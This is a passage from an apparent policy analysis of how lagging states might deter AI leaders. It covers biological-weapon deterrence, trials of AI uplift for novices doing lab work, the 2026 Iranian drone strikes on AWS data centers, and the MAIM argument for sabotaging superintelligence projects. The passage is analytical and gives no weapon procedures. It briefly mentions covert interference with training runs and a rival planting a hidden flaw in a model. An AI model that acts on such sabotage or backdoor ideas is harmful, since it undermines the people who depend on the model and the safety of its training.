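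The evidence that the United States deterred Iraq is somewhat better. Before the war, Secretary of State James Baker warned of terrible consequences if Iraq used biological or chemical weapons. Iraq's foreign minister reportedly said years later that he had understood this as a nuclear threat, though this is only one official's account.

Iraq's orders to its missile crews would have made sense as a deterrent if Iraq had told anyone about them. In 1995 Iraq said the weapons were for deterrence, but UN inspectors found evidence that it had also planned to use them in surprise attacks, for which secrecy makes more sense.

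By 2003 Iraq had shut down its program and no longer had biological or chemical weapons, but the belief that it still had them was the main American argument for invading.

### Who would suffer from a contagious weapon

A contagious disease can spread beyond the country it is used against. Cross and Carus think the COVID-19 pandemic has probably made states even less willing to release one deliberately, since it showed how unpredictable that spread can be.

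The weaker state might well suffer more from a pandemic it started. If it were poor, it would probably have to wait for the country it had attacked to make the vaccine. At the end of 2021, roughly a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID vaccine, compared with about three-quarters in rich ones.

Wealth doesn't guarantee a good response to an epidemic. COVID killed over a million Americans. A very isolated country might keep a disease out for a while, as North Korea apparently did until 2022 by closing its borders. A government planning an attack could vaccinate its own people first, but a campaign that large would be hard to hide and might reveal the plan.

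A weapon that isn't contagious avoids most of this, but it harms only those directly exposed. A threat to use a contagious weapon is most believable from a government that expects to be destroyed anyway. The "fail-deadly" weapon that Choussat describes relies on this logic, and it might deter an invasion. It would not deter sanctions or prevent the loss of a trade dispute, because no government would start a pandemic over either.

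### What AI does for beginners

The best evidence on whether AI helps people do the laboratory work comes from a trial by Active Site, a research organization. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Participants worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a non-dangerous type used in gene therapy.

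Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the results are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. On one of the easier tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect or made success less likely. People with AI tended to get further before failing.

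The models often gave wrong answers on the harder design work, and both the group with AI and the group without it rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the group with AI came to think less of it, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

AI looks much more impressive on computer-based tasks. METR (2026) notes that an OpenAI model from early 2025 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI did better on computer-based biology problems than beginners with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The gap between these results and Active Site's suggests that much of the difficulty is in manual work and noticing when something has gone wrong.

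AI companies have relied mostly on tests that don't involve a laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In a small trial, plans written by people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause serious harm. Neither company had shown that a beginner could build a weapon with its model's help.

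All these models are now well over a year old. A weak effect in mid-2025 is poor evidence about the models of December 2026, especially since better models should make fewer of the design mistakes that held people back. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months for this reason.

Even a large effect on beginners might not increase the danger by as much. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect.

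### What AI does for a state with experts

Governments can hire trained biologists, so the Active Site trial provides little evidence of how much AI would help them. GovAI urges researchers to start piloting trials with experts, but warns that some of the trials still needed will be much harder to design and run.

There are hints that the effect on experts could be substantial. OpenAI had a model suggest changes to a routine method for joining pieces of DNA, and when scientists tested them, the method became many times more efficient. That was harmless work on a well-understood method, and it doesn't measure how much a weapons program would gain.

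AI may be most useful to a covert weapons program as a substitute for colleagues. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right that covert programs fail because people can't share what they know, a model trained on the relevant literature that could be consulted without risking a leak would relieve part of the problem. But it couldn't teach skills that nobody has written down, and scientists could still be too frightened to tell a general that the project isn't working. Safeguards on commercial models would do little to stop a government, which could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

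AI would help with the secrecy problem only by making a bluff more plausible. If everyone believed that a small state could build a biological weapon with AI, an unproven claim to have one might provide some deterrence even if it were false. But the state would also risk being invaded, as Iraq was in 2003.

### Whether a leading state could protect itself

Attackers have had the economic advantage so far. American intelligence put the cost of Iraq's biological program at $100 million to $200 million. By 2003 the Pentagon had spent over $250 million vaccinating its troops against one disease, and only 83,000 of 2.4 million had received all their shots. Koblentz also reported that a new vaccine typically took eight to ten years to develop, while turning a disease into a weapon took two or three.

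Vaccine development has become much faster since then. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorized it that December. Nearly all of the 11 months went on testing and manufacturing, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only two days. AI would help more if it could predict which vaccines were safe, or design ones that worked against whole families of viruses and could be made before an attack.

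Suppose AI did cut the whole process to 100 days. An outbreak that began with 1,000 cases and doubled every five days would, in theory, reach a billion cases in that time. If masks and other precautions slowed the doubling time to 20 days, it would reach 32,000. A fast vaccine is therefore of little use without measures that slow the spread in the first weeks.

Masks and air filters work whatever the disease is. At $50 each, good reusable masks for all 340 million Americans would cost $17 billion, less than a third of the Army's latest contract for Patriot missiles. Filtering the air in millions of buildings would cost far more and take much longer.

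People also need to know when to put the masks on. In 2003 no system could detect a biological attack as it happened. Laboratories can now look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage or in samples from travelers, and AI could help flag suspicious ones. This monitoring works only after people are infected, but it might warn of an attack weeks before hospitals noticed a pattern.

AI could help identify the attacker too. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and nobody noticed until its leaders went on trial, because it had used harmless versions by mistake. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took seven years to name its suspect. In a later competition, software for analyzing engineered DNA correctly identified which of more than a thousand laboratories a sample came from about four times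 in five. Those laboratories had shared their work openly, which a secret weapons program wouldn't do.

Better attribution would mainly help the leading state, since an attacker that expected to be identified would have to fear retaliation, including nuclear retaliation. It might also help the weaker state by clearing it of blame for a natural outbreak. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* warns that governments could mistake such an outbreak for an attack. A country that had openly threatened to use disease would be the first suspect.

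Getting people vaccinated may take longer than developing the technology. Before the 2003 war with Iraq, the United States set out to vaccinate its soldiers and medical workers against smallpox. It vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel within about a year, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it was aiming for. Soldiers were under orders, but civilian medical workers could decline, which was reasonable when they saw no cases of smallpox.

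A leading state could therefore probably protect its armed forces and senior officials within a few years, and much of that protection already exists. Protecting the whole population well enough to ignore the threat would probably take a decade or longer, unless AI greatly speeds up construction and medical testing as well as research. The state's allies would probably take even longer, and an attacker could target the least protected of them.

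During that decade, more states might become able to build such a weapon. A leading state that couldn't yet protect its citizens, and couldn't tell from outside which laboratories were dangerous, would be tempted to bomb the ones it suspected. The weaker state would have to decide whether to admit to its program before an attack, which might provoke one, or afterwards, when it would be too late to deter it.

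## Whether the leader's own data centers are a weak point

Unlike a biological threat, a threat to bomb a data center doesn't depend on secrecy, because the building can't move and everyone knows what a drone can do to it. In March 2026 Iran knocked out American-owned data centers in the Gulf for months. But the lost charges were only about 1% of Amazon's cloud revenue, and the strikes had no visible effect on the American war effort. Most of the computing power behind the American lead in AI is in the United States, where few states could attack it physically without risking a much larger war.

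### What a leader would lose

Companies train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, packed close together so they can exchange data quickly. Stargate UAE, a computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, will draw one gigawatt of power and cost $30 billion. Iran could build more than 850,000 Shahed drones for that money. The supply of new chips is vulnerable too, since factories in Taiwan make nearly all the best ones.

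An attack on a data center would most likely delay the leader. A company that lost the building where it was training a model could restart from a saved copy somewhere else, but it would have to find free chips. It would also lose money, and if investors decided data centers were unsafe, the losses could spread to every company whose share price depends on AI.

The leader is less likely to lose military capability. A model's parameters fit on a few disks, so armed forces can keep copies in many places, and 64 chips are enough to run a large model such as Kimi K3. A government short of computing power would presumably give its military priority over chatbot users. It would lose more if it relied on running millions of AI researchers at once.

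### The strikes on Amazon

On March 1, the day after the war began, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). This was apparently the first physical attack on a data center belonging to one of the largest cloud companies, according to The Stack. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

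Cloud companies prepare for fires and power cuts by dividing each region into "availability zones", each with one or more data centers, so that one zone can take over if another fails. But Iran hit two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who had relied on a second zone could therefore lose both. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026).

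In mid-September the Bahrain region was still effectively offline, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS announced that it could not recover data customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, and it gave no date for restoring service. Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy.

AWS waived its March charges in the region, worth about $150 million, and then kept billing suspended, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). AWS's second-quarter revenue was $42.2 billion, so the waived charges were about 1% of its average monthly revenue of $14 billion. Repairs and lost customers would add to the loss. Still, Amazon has committed $220 billion to investment in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure.

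Iran got a good return on its drones. Even if it used 100 Shaheds for these hits, they would have cost $3.5 million, less than a fortieth of the charges waived for one month. But the American air campaign went on for weeks afterwards. The damaged sites were general cloud facilities, so the attack is weak evidence about what would happen if a state destroyed the data center where a lab trains its best models.

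### Iran's threats against AI sites

In March the Revolutionary Guard also declared sites in the region linked to 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site, whose location had not been public, was near an air base that hosts American troops (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

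Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, later explicitly tried to use these sites as a deterrent. In October he threatened American data centers and AI sites across the region if the United States attacked again, according to PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). He repeated the threat in a CNN interview published on November 30 (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said, and predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century".

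That prediction is very hard to believe. Stephen N R (2026) notes in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei gave no evidence for it and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States to have around half of the world's data center market by 2030. Many of the Gulf's AI sites don't exist yet. The UAE campus that includes Stargate is supposed to reach five gigawatts, but only the first 200 megawatts, or 4%, were due to come online in 2026.

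Iran may have more influence over the Gulf governments. Andreas Krieg, a security specialist at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that Rezaei was also trying to get Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha to talk Washington out of another attack, according to a Global Times article by 文远 (2026), *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*. Krieg expects the threat to change where companies build and what it costs them, but not to end the Gulf's AI ambitions.

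The evidence on investment is mixed. The developer Pure Data Centre Group paused its plans in the Middle East. OpenAI, the intended first tenant of the UAE campus, still had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), though it may have had other reasons. But Microsoft promised that same month to spend over $10 billion on AI infrastructure in the region by 2030.

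Data centers give Iran less leverage than the Strait of Hormuz does. Most Gulf oil has to leave through the strait, but a company that finds Abu Dhabi too dangerous can build in Texas if residents there allow it. There is also no good evidence that the threat to data centers has deterred anyone. Trump said on November 29 that there should be no new attack on Iran until Israel had a stable government, a reason unrelated to data centers.

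### Spreading out and digging in

The UAE began reviewing its plans soon after Iran's first strikes. Six people told Reuters that it was revising the five-gigawatt data center project, originally planned as a single campus of 26 square kilometers. The first phase will probably go ahead on that site with extra protection, and the rest will probably be spread over several sites. Officials are considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The new designs include interceptors and jammers, and probably blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

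Spreading a data center campus across several sites limits what one raid can destroy, but it makes air defense more expensive. A gun that reaches two kilometers covers about 13 square kilometers, so a handful could cover a single campus, while each dispersed site would need its own guns. None of these guns would stop a ballistic missile. Separate sites can easily serve different users, but training one model across them is harder because the chips have to keep exchanging results over long distances.

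### Deterring a bid for dominance

Rezaei threatened AI sites to prevent an attack on Iran. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that great powers could use such threats to stop a rival from building superintelligence at all. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would have a strong reason to stop the leading state before it finished building a superintelligence. If the leader lost control of it, every country would be in danger, and if the leader kept control, it could dominate them all. Sabotaging the project would also be much easier than protecting it, so a leader that understood this would expect the project to fail and would not attempt it. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),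 by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Sabotage could escalate in stages. A rival would begin by spying, then quietly interfere with training through hackers or insiders. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the leader might not realize anyone had interfered. The next stages would be open cyberattacks on cooling or power, physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, so their argument depends more on hacking than on missiles or drones.

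They also doubt that a leader could protect its data centers by building them underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees would still be a problem. They want great powers to agree not to fortify their largest data centers, and to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from one that only serves consumers. The UAE is now moving toward fortifying its data centers, though it isn't trying to build superintelligence.

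Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring military dominance should expect rivals to attack data centers and chip factories to prevent it. They allow three exceptions: the rivals might not understand the stakes, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could still win the race. The last exception may apply to China, whose best models are only months behind the leader's.

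### Objections and replies

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States got superintelligence. If China did, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

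The claim about sabotage faces the most objections. AI improves gradually, and the leader could add computing power a little at a time, so there might never be an obvious moment to attack. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Small early attacks could also show the leader where the limits are.

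The comparison with jets works only if the rival can see what the leader is doing. China might miss a sudden breakthrough in algorithms, and many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney thinks American labs probably aren't secure enough to keep Chinese spies out, and that the dangerous stage would probably last months or years, long enough for China to notice. But he concedes that spies can more easily report what a lab has built than predict what it will lead to.

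The United States might keep training AI models in hardened or scattered data centers. Delaney answers that American computing power is very concentrated today and that defending it would take a lot of time, effort and money, which might let China catch up. China could also make the American military afraid to use an American model by planting a hidden flaw in it, or just by claiming to have done so.

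Retaliation is the most serious objection to physical attacks, because most of the leader's computing power is on its own soil. China apparently has no long-range missile it could fire at the United States without raising fears that it was nuclear. Delaney answers that China could start with hacking and deniable sabotage, and that a government afraid of losing its sovereignty would accept great risks. Katzke and Futerman likewise think a rival might expect to keep a limited attack from becoming a nuclear war.

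Hacking is safer, but it may not cause enough delay. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet caused a delay of under three months, less than half of what Delaney's threshold requires. An AI project may be easier to disrupt than a centrifuge plant, but nobody has publicly shown that hackers could delay one by half a year.

### Who could make the threat

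Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about deterrence between superpowers. They group small pariah states with terrorists as "rogue actors" who should be kept away from advanced chips, and they don't expect such states to take part in a stable system of deterrence.

Russia may be the lagging state best placed to make such a threat. Delaney suggests it might have more reason than China to attack American AI, since it can't compete in AI any other way. It also has skilled hackers, missiles that can reach the United States, and a nuclear arsenal that makes retaliation dangerous. North Korea has the same advantages on a smaller scale. But both countries would be relying on expensive nuclear arsenals to get away with an attack, so sabotage is less of a cheap equalizer for them.

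Iran has no nuclear weapons, and its Shaheds fly at most about 1,240 miles. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, is over 6,000 miles away. Iran could try hacking, or smuggle in small drones as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb. But it would have to disable many sites to slow American AI noticeably, and an attack on American soil would probably increase public support for the war.

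A lagging state would also gain little from the delay itself. If Iran somehow set American labs back by three months, it would still have no frontier model, while Chinese labs such as Moonshot might catch up with the American ones.

### How much computing power is within reach

How long an attack would set the leader back depends on the share of its computing power that it loses and how fast it is adding more. Suppose its total would normally double in a year, and that chip factories and construction sites elsewhere carry on as planned. If an attack destroys a fraction f of the total, the leader gets back to where it was after

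log₂(1 + f) years

| Share destroyed | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 months |
| 18% | 2.9 months |
| 41% | 6 months |
| 100% | 12 months |

Epoch AI estimates that countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI computing power. Even if American companies owned all of it and an attacker destroyed every chip, the companies would need less than three months to recover. To cause a six-month setback, the attacker would have to destroy about 41% of the leader's total computing power, most of it in the United States.

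The answer changes if the attacker can hit chip factories, because then the leader can't replace what it loses. China could do that in Taiwan, but the attack would also cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips, including those that reach Chinese labs.

The Gulf could also become more important. If American companies came to rely on it for a quarter of their computing power, losing all of that capacity would set them back by nearly four months. Governments could track this reliance by publishing how much AI capacity their companies have in each country, including sites still under construction.

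The table also assumes that work can move easily from a destroyed site to the surviving ones. Amazon's customers mostly managed this, but a frontier training run might be much harder to move. A lab could test this by switching off its largest site without warning and timing how long its other sites take to resume the run. If they needed only a few days, an attacker who destroyed the largest site would do very little harm beyond making the lab pay to replace it.
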